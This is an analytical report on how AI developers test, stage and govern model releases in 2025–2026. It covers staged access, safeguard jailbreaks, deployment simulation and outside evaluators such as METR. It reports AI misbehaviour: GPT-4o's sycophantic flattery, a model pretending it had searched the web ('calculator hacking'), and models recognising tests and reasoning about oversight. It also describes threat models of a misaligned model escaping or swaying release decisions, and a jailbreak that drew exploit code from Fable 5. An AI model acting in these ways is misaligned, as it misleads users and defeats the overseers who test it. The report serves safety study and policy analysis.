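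Anthropic has kept both the restricted and public versions through each update. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the restricted version scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks and the public version 74.6%, with the difference coming from tasks where the safeguards intervened. Ordinary users lose very little on that test, but they lose much more in the restricted fields, where flagged cybersecurity requests normally go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

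Limiting access to the stronger configuration also limits who can test it independently. Shortly after the June launch, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had ranked Fable 5 first on its index, but no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 were available, as *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* noted.

### The hidden safeguard

In the 319-page system card, Anthropic described another safeguard in Fable 5, invisible to users, that limited the model's help with developing advanced AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Fable 5 silently passed such requests to a less capable model. According to the card's change log, Anthropic later revised the description "to reflect a safeguard that triggers fallback to an Opus model", so the original safeguard may have weakened Fable 5's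 own answers instead.

Researchers objected. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have it. The day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction, citing national security and its ban on using Claude to build competing systems.

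A hidden safeguard also makes outside tests less reliable. Someone measuring how well Fable 5 could do AI research would have recorded the weaker answers as the model's best work, and so underestimated the danger of the same model with its safeguards off, including when Anthropic uses it internally.

### The 18-day suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models, barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality.

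Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner. They had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On this account, which comes from the company whose product the government had stopped, the researchers had got past a safeguard without reaching any of the abilities that made Fable 5 unusually dangerous.

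The Commerce Department restored some access to Mythos 5 first, letting a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use it again on 26 June. Its letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, Fortune (2026) reported. Mythos 5, the configuration with fewer safeguards, may have been easier to restore because Anthropic knew exactly who its users were.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also caused more false alarms for customers during routine coding.

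Anthropic objected to the government "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. It proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. A scale like this could help a developer decide in advance which faults should end a release. Anthropic published the proposal only after the dispute, when it had a commercial interest in a high threshold for withdrawal.

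### The restricted functions of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had also recently done a limited release, because Washington had asked it to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The company planned to restrict access to GPT-6 Astra as a whole for only a few days, which is enough to catch problems with the service but leaves little time to study and repair faults.

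OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber functions for longer. Under its normal safeguards, Astra completed almost none of the attack-writing tasks it could do when configured for authorised security work. In November OpenAI restricted a whole model, GPT-6 Cyber, to vetted customers.

Both companies therefore sold a broadly useful model and restricted its most dangerous uses, though Anthropic first withheld a whole model from the public for nine weeks while defenders used it. OpenAI's method let ordinary customers benefit sooner, but almost from the start its safeguards had to stop attackers from misusing a model with Critical cyber capability. If the safeguards failed, an attacker with an ordinary account might gain access to abilities meant for vetted testers.

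Outsiders have trouble comparing the restricted models. Anthropic lists a cybersecurity score of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 beside 61% for GPT-6 Cyber, but each company's score comes from its own set of tasks, so readers can't tell from them which model would help an attacker more.

### What selected users reveal and miss

Selected users can reveal a great deal about what a model does when skilled people use it. The Glasswing partners had large codebases, experts who could check the results and good reasons to use the model intensively. A developer could hardly reproduce all of that in its own laboratory. The partners' results show what defenders can gain and suggest what equally skilled attackers could do.

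Limited releases are much weaker evidence about misuse by the public. A bank's security team has permission to test the bank's systems and would lose its access to the model if it attacked someone else's. It also has no need to trick a model whose cybersecurity safeguards are already off. Months of trouble-free use of Mythos Preview therefore could not show whether Fable 5's safeguards would withstand strangers trying to bypass them. Ordinary customers also use a model in ways that no admissions team would think to include.

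A small group is also likely to miss rare faults. If 50 organisations each run 100 sessions a day for 60 days, they run 300,000 sessions in total. If a serious fault appears once in a million sessions, they have about a 26% chance of seeing it at least once. A public product with ten million sessions a day would produce about ten cases a day. The chance of seeing the fault in the preview could be much lower if it appears only when someone tries to bypass a safeguard.

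Choosing different users would help with some of this. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, to bring in a wider range of uses. Auditors might also report unflattering results more freely if the developer could not take away their access. But even with a board, a limited release would have a few hundred users rather than millions, and the board would still have to keep out the people most likely to cause harm.

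Withdrawing a hosted model is technically easy, but it becomes expensive once customers pay for the model and build their work on it. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone at short notice, but it was under a legal order and disputed the reason for it. A company deciding for itself would have to weigh a possible danger against definite losses and angry customers. Early sales can therefore make a preview less useful as a test, because the developer becomes less willing to act on a bad result. Free access, a fixed end date and a warning that the service may stop would make withdrawal easier.

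### Is staged release still necessary?

Releasing a model to a few people first may add little protection if the developer already has tests that bring out dangerous capabilities, safeguards that resist attack, monitors that catch misuse and a margin for error. The case for staging is even weaker when the model is only slightly more capable than those already on sale. Staging also delays access for people with legitimate work and gives the organisations that get the model early an advantage over the rest.

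This argument depends on how good the other measures are, and there is reason to doubt them. AISI broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards within hours, and Anthropic overlooked the gap in its biological weapons classifiers for months. Fable 5 is less clear-cut, since its testing was unusually thorough and Anthropic described the bypass as minor, but researchers still got past safeguards that had survived more than 1,000 hours of attack. A developer therefore can't be sure before release that its safeguards are good enough to make a staged release unnecessary.

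Some new models also bring a large jump in capability, as Mythos Preview did. Its case also shows a limit of the argument, because good safeguards on one company's model don't stop attackers from using another. If rivals will soon build something similar, defenders need time to repair their software, however well the first developer protects its own product. There is therefore still a case for giving defenders a head start, even if staging no longer helps find faults.

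A developer could also hold back only the riskiest ways of using a hosted model. At first, it could restrict further training of the model, and tools that let the model work through long tasks alone, to trusted users or a group small enough for staff to watch closely. Customers often build such tools themselves, so the developer would need usage limits and monitoring to enforce the restriction on tools. This approach would inconvenience most customers less than delaying the whole model, and the developer could remove the limits one at a time as it gathered evidence.

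Staged access is much more valuable if the developer intends to publish the weights. Hosted access is then the developer's last chance to find a serious fault and decide not to publish, provided the weights don't leak first.

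## What only ordinary use reveals

A developer that completely separated testing from release would finish its tests before the first customer used the model. Some faults would get through however good the tests were, because they are too rare to appear in a sample the company can afford, develop only over a long conversation, or arise in a situation no tester thought of. A limited release catches some of these, but it reaches few people, and they are not typical of the public.

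### How much a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model fails in a certain way in a share p of conversations. If testers run n independent conversations, the chance that they never see the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they don't see it, they can exclude, with 95% confidence, any failure rate for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate they can't exclude satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n.

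Ten thousand clean conversations therefore still allow a failure rate of up to 0.03%. In a product with 1.2 billion conversations a week, that is up to 360,000 failures a week. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they would have reached 1.2 billion conversations with two or three each. The true failure rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To exclude more than 100 failures a week, testers would need about 36 million clean conversations.

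The calculation assumes that the test conversations are independent and come from the same mix as real ones. Testers who run 100 scripts 100 times each have 10,000 conversations, but if the result depends mainly on the script, they have learned little more than they would from 100. The limit is then closer to 3%. The calculation also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half, the limit doubles from 0.03% to 0.06%. The model must also be the same one customers will use, and it must behave in the test as it would with them.

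Tests with deliberately hostile prompts can find a fault that would take millions of ordinary conversations to appear. But they don't show how often customers will encounter it, because real conversations contain a different mix of prompts.

The worst failures may matter even at much lower rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one, while a product with 1.2 billion conversations a week would produce about 120 such failures a week. Real traffic can also miss rare failures. The researchers examined about 700,000 samples of GPT-5.4's use after its release and found no new kind of misbehaviour, but they could rule out only kinds more common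 than about 0.003%.

### OpenAI's doctrine of iterative deployment

OpenAI responds to the limits of testing with iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually more capable models and using what each one reveals to make the next safer. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the company's reasoning. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden jump. If that were true, today's models would offer little practice for AGI, and the company should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to justify, as it says it did with GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of more useful systems and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

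OpenAI expects three benefits: it learns about misuse and safety, society has time to adapt, and people get useful products. Its earlier statement, *Our approach to AI safety*, also claimed that first-hand experience with AI had brought people into the debate about it more effectively than discussion alone.

OpenAI itself accepts that the doctrine has limits, because a model's risks may one day be unacceptable even given its benefits. The company might then test the model in a secure setting, admit only trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed rather than the AI itself. Before publishing weights, it wants to consider how a malicious person could modify them.

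If progress is continuous, each model is only slightly more capable than the last, so its failures should usually be only slightly worse, and experience with one model is a fair guide to the next. A large jump in capability, such as the one to Claude Mythos Preview, makes that experience a less reliable guide.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that the post subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The staged release of GPT-2 gives him some support, since it followed much the same approach as the newer doctrine. The burden of proof also matters a great deal because, before a launch, often neither the company nor its critics can prove whether a model has a rare fault.

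In 2026 OpenAI extended the doctrine and added conditions to it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that the worry about GPT-2 had been "misplaced" but had led the company to discover iterative deployment. He extended the idea to society's defences. If models make it easier to create a pathogen, for example, society will need countermeasures that work against any pathogen. He also expected periods when OpenAI would have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers before continuing its work, and he could imagine giving users less freedom for the sake of resilience.

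OpenAI restated the doctrine in July, after a model built for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not covered. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". This is good evidence for expanding use in small, closely monitored steps, but weaker evidence for public release, because OpenAI found the faults during internal use.

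On 28 September, OpenAI held back a model because its own researchers had raised concerns, and the next day it introduced always-on agents called Dots (CityNews, *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns*, 2026). Altman warns in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that it would be "very bad" if AI companies and the world treated the next four years like the last four.

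### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, had a fault that OpenAI's tests missed but that became clear within days of its release. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

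During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals that measure qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably pushed the model towards sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Other changes included better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

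OpenAI then ran offline tests of the update, which use prepared prompts and no live users, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the model. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec discourages it and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

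Despite a few experts' doubts, the company launched the update because test results were good and users in the trial had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The trial was a poor check for excessive agreement because it partly measured what the training had rewarded. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well in a test of approval, even if it does so by agreeing with things it should question. A test of whether the model challenged harmful or mistaken ideas would have provided more independent evidence.

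OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as the company intended. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI started adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early in an "alpha" phase, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

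OpenAI learned from public use that more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had fully appreciated. But the experts had noticed a problem before the launch, and the company could have tested for sycophancy then instead of discovering the fault by releasing the update to hundreds of millions of people. The fault was common enough to become obvious over a weekend, but one that affected a few isolated users could have lasted much longer.

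### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Partly because of this, Apollo Research gave little weight to the good behaviour it saw in GPT-6 Astra.

Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for an earlier model, GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each record of a conversation or task came from a test or from real use. One monitor checked the model's reasoning for explicit statements that its behaviour was being tested, and another checked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about the grading or oversight process. The table shows how often each sign appeared in real conversations, in tests for scheming and in tests for reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating).

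| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the record as a test | 5.38% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Model states in its reasoning that it is in a test | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

The separate copies also recognised at least 98.9% of the runs in each of four sets of capability tests as tests. They relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations they mistook for tests came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

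The first row shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it thinks about being tested during the test. The other two rows come closer to measuring this, although a monitor can't find thoughts that the model leaves out of its written reasoning. None of the three percentages shows how often the model changed its behaviour, but the researchers found that reasoning about being tested was more likely to affect its decisions in tests of this kind than in conversations built from real use.

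A larger sample does not solve this problem. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, it could pass a million recognisable tests and still fail often with customers. The 3/n limit would then describe only the model's behaviour in tests.

### Replaying past conversations on a new model

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. In a method Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation, researchers randomly sample user messages from recent conversations with a model already in use. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and the new model writes the next reply, which no user sees.

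An automated audit searches the new model's replies in replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds. The share of replies in each category is used to forecast how often the model will misbehave in that way after release. After release, the researchers check the forecast by applying the same graders to real conversations. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.38% for real conversations.

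The researchers tried the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When the frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests made from prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. The method's one mistake was to predict a fall in sexual content from GPT-5.2, when the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

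It was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the researchers completed their final forecasts after the release but before they looked at the results. Their main hypothesis was that these replay forecasts would be more accurate than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. The results did not support this hypothesis, because the forecasts were better in only 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. But they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

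The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay system and the real product. Without them, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers have since corrected what they suspect was the main cause, but a developer relying on the original forecast would have greatly underestimated the behavior.

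Replay is harder when a model acts on files and websites, because connecting an untested model to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. For coding tasks, the researchers had another AI model simulate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the code and records of past tool use. When a judge tried to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI now uses simulations at launch, and its *Safety overview* (2026) lists the simulation of internal coding tasks among the most important facts about Astra's safety.

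Privacy rules limit which conversations developers can replay. For the ChatGPT forecasts, the researchers used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise traffic, and traffic from developers who build on OpenAI's models. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with attached files. Software removed identifying details, and the paper reports only overall rates. These limits protect users, but researchers may miss some of the most important faults, since people may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive.

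Outside testers can't use these private records, so the researchers tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI cautions that volunteered conversations may not represent more sensitive uses, and that AI use has changed since they were collected.

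Replay makes realistic testing depend on earlier releases. An established company can test a new model before releasing it only because people are already using an older one, while a new company with no users has nothing of its own to replay. If the established company stopped releasing models for a long time, its records would increasingly show how people use outdated systems. Even recent records may not cover a new function, because people rarely ask for what the current model can't do.

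### Testing whole conversations

The replay forecasts cover only one new reply at a time. Williams and colleagues tried continuing the conversations and did not find that this improved the forecasts, but some dangers may depend on what the user says next. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's warning of 13 November 2026 that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model may respond well to the first message and badly by the fifth.

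Business Standard describes an Anthropic example in which a user wants help with a romance scam but gradually presents it as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says, so that each run can develop differently. A grader then reads the whole conversation and fails the model if any of its replies was inappropriate.

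If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a 20-reply conversation has about an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. The real chance may be higher if the user learns from each refusal. Scores from conversations of different lengths are therefore hard to compare.

Anthropic also recommends counting unnecessary refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test of refusals but fail people who need support. The company advises developers to check AI graders against human experts and to report statistical uncertainty. Even so, an AI playing a user may not behave as real people do, and the tested model may notice that it is in a test.

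### The argument against delaying public release

The case for ordinary use goes beyond finding faults. AI Futures Notes opposes delaying only the launch, partly because its author thinks a safety check at launch comes too late to stop an AI from taking control from humans. The takeover would follow a public launch, but the model would have acquired its dangerous goals earlier, when its predecessor helped build it.

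The company could try to keep such a model from the public, but the author doubts this would work. The model might appear safe in tests, influence the people deciding on its release, or escape. Thieves might steal it, or competition might push the company to sell it.

A wider gap between internal and public models would also leave society less prepared. Fewer people could use the newest AI to study safety or coordinate their response, and power would be more concentrated in the company. The author thinks that releasing a model only to selected partners would do little to solve these problems. When the company finally launched a new model, the public would face a larger jump in capability.

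There is some evidence of such a gap. thezvi presumes that Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is several releases ahead of the public models for internal purposes, although different measures of its lead give different results.

The author expects a delay to reduce misuse in the short term, have unclear effects over one to five years, and probably be harmful in the long term. The author also considers having companies release only models well behind the frontier, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. This might work against misuse, but it would be very costly, and one sudden release could leave society unprepared. The author accepts that delaying public release might be a first step towards delaying internal use, and calls all these conclusions tentative.

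The argument is convincing against a policy that restricts only the launch. It is a weaker reason to release a model quickly, because the company could narrow the gap by limiting its own use of the model. Risk reports on unreleased models can also help, since they inform the public without giving attackers access. However, people learn less from a report than from using the model.

### Harms that a withdrawal can't undo

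Learning from release works only if the company can repair or bear the damage from the first failures. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update in a day, but it could not undo decisions that people had already made on the model's advice. Likewise, once someone has learned from a model how to make a weapon, closing their account does not remove the knowledge.

A fault that appears once in 10 million conversations will still appear many times in a widely used product. If it produces a rude reply, the company can collect many examples with little harm done. But if it gives an attacker the missing step for a biological weapon, one case could be catastrophic, and the company might learn of it only after the attack.

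Those who favour delay therefore have the better case on biological weapons. Altman's own example supports them, because countermeasures that work against any pathogen take time to develop, and releasing dangerous abilities before then would give attackers a head start. But the delay need not apply to the whole model. AI Futures Notes suggests that attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, but that refusals can block biological misuse with less harm to defenders. If those refusals are reliable, a company can offer the rest of the model through hosted access, though it should not publish the weights.

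A head start like Project Glasswing's helps defenders against cyberattacks at first, but a long delay before wider release leaves many smaller organisations without the best tools to defend themselves.

Ordinary use reveals faults in tone, needless refusals and many kinds of bad advice better than pre-release testing does, because these problems are common and people notice them quickly. The company should still release updates to a small share of users first and be ready to reverse them, because some bad advice does lasting harm.

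The danger that a misaligned model will influence its successors calls for limits on internal use, which a delayed launch does not provide.

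## Who tests and who decides on release

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but the company released it anyway. Other people decided how much weight to give the testers' concerns. Whether a bad test result delays a launch depends on who receives it, who can object and who makes the final decision.

### How a test result reaches the people who decide

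Large developers describe these steps in a safety framework, a published policy on severe risks. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff report their results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees that recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the decision and can do so without waiting for the group's advice. OpenAI's board can review and reverse the decision.

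Under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025, senior leaders review a model's safety evaluation when they make the "go/no-go" decision on launching it. If the model exceeds one of Amazon's thresholds for dangerous capability, the team that ran the tests reports this to the senior vice-president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards before deployment. The executive responsible for the model is therefore among the first to learn of a bad result, and can order changes quickly but may also have the most to lose from a delay.

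Under the policy Anthropic used until February 2026, its testers reported to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. After experts inside and outside the company had commented, the two decided together whether to release a model and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had a second decision-maker whose job was to apply the safety policy, but both were executives of the company that wanted to sell the model.

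*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve such frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each one on 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

The frameworks scored poorly on independent challenge to management. For having a dedicated executive risk officer, Anthropic scored 75%, three other companies scored 25%, and the other eight, including OpenAI and Amazon, scored 0%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. The researchers often could not tell who made the final decision or could veto it.

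Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments. The median score for governance was 20%, while a company that adopted the best governance practices found among its peers would score 75%. This gap was wider than in any other area the study covered. Companies could close much of it without new science, since other industries already have risk officers and auditors. However, a company may have good practices that it has not published, or may ignore those it has published.

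### Internal, contracted and embedded evaluators

A developer can have its own employees test a model, contract an outside organisation to do it, or embed outside evaluators with its staff for months. The three arrangements differ in what evaluators can see and say.

| | Internal team | Contracted evaluator | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Checkpoints, training data and colleagues throughout development | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes for only a few days | Close to an employee's, with agreed exclusions |
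| Pay | A salary and often shares | A fee, or free access and computing credits | METR accepts no pay from developers but does use free access and credits |
| Right to publish | The company decides | Often needs the company's approval | METR needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact some details |
| Power to stop a launch | Can warn those who decide | Can warn the company, or the public if the contract allows | Can warn both the company and the public |

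None of these evaluators can stop a launch on their own authority. They can only persuade someone who has that power.

Internal testers have several advantages over outside ones. Apollo Research could tell Anthropic that an early Claude Opus 4 schemed, but it took Anthropic's own staff to trace another of the model's faults to missing training examples. Internal testers can also examine a model months before outsiders receive it and work with the engineers on a repair. They also have influence. Members of Anthropic's safety team took their worries about Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly to Amodei and got another week for tests. An outsider with the same worries might not have found anyone willing to listen so close to the launch.

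These advantages are a good reason to have evaluators in the product organisation, where they can influence a model's design as well as judge the finished model. But working closely with the product team also makes it harder for them to report bad news. Their promotions may depend on managers who want to launch, and they may own shares that would rise in value if the product succeeds. If managers overrule them, the public may never find out.

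Outsiders can publish their disagreement. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing. An employee could have made the same points, but Anthropic would have decided whether to publish them.

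Outside testers have long depended on developers for access. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 while it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the conclusion that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final version and further training of the model by the evaluators themselves. METR described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots, for which the companies provided non-public access and computing credits.

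### METR's team inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are meant to combine an insider's knowledge with an outsider's freedom to speak. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September 2026. He argued that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

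On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may share details of the architecture when the stakes justify it. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. To protect secrets, the six do not share their work with other METR researchers, even those with separate Anthropic projects.

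Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

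Most evaluators will get less access than METR. Anthropic plans three tiers, according to NDTV. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier, the only one that provides access like an employee's. SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in the August risk report. The lowest tier does not meet Anthropic's own four requirements for outside evaluation, which include freedom to publish.

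### What METR found in November

METR's first major findings after the announcement came from an older project, a study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR conducted the study between 12 August and 29 October and published its report on 5 November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study had begun well before the embedded evaluators arrived and was separate from their work.

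The report is still good evidence of what deep access can add. METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled depended partly on three unreleased models, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists as Models 2, 3 and 4. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to the newer, unreleased models it had included, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was also confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, which outsiders could hardly have established without internal data.

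Anthropic's policy has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. This was her own reading, not a formal METR finding. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. METR can therefore produce evidence and argue about it publicly, but Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own threshold.

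The redactions limited how far others could join that argument. "We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He explained that the details were commercially sensitive, and that they might help other developers speed up their research, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. The second reason is a serious safety argument for secrecy. But both reasons support the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how many Anthropic would have made for safety alone. As Infobae notes, the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

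### How independent are the evaluators?

METR is more financially independent than most contractors. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. In August 2026, METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, so it is unlikely to depend on any one developer's free model use to keep operating.

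It is harder for METR to do without a company's permission. Experts cited by NDTV worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not get access to the next model, so even an honest one may soften a judgement to keep its place. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners answer to a regulator and the bank cannot replace them.

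The team's small size is another problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. In November, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, at least 16 for every METR employee on the team.

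A small team can find a lot by examining one system closely. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same with OpenAI's monitoring and also found several. A test of a finished model would have missed these weaknesses because they were in the companies' systems.

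Access may also be narrower than a company promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the commitment but argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is providing everything that "employee-like access" implies, because both have intellectual property to protect. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose the limits of access and any redactions. Those conditions would at least let readers see what an evaluator could not examine.

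A review can also come too late to affect a launch. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, 67 and 83 days after the report. Reviews that late can still improve the next report. An evaluator already inside the company could object sooner, if the company showed it the evidence before deciding whether to launch.

### Three decisions against a launch

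Developers have sometimes held models back without an outside order. These decisions are the best evidence of whether companies put safety first, but only where safety conflicted with commercial interest.

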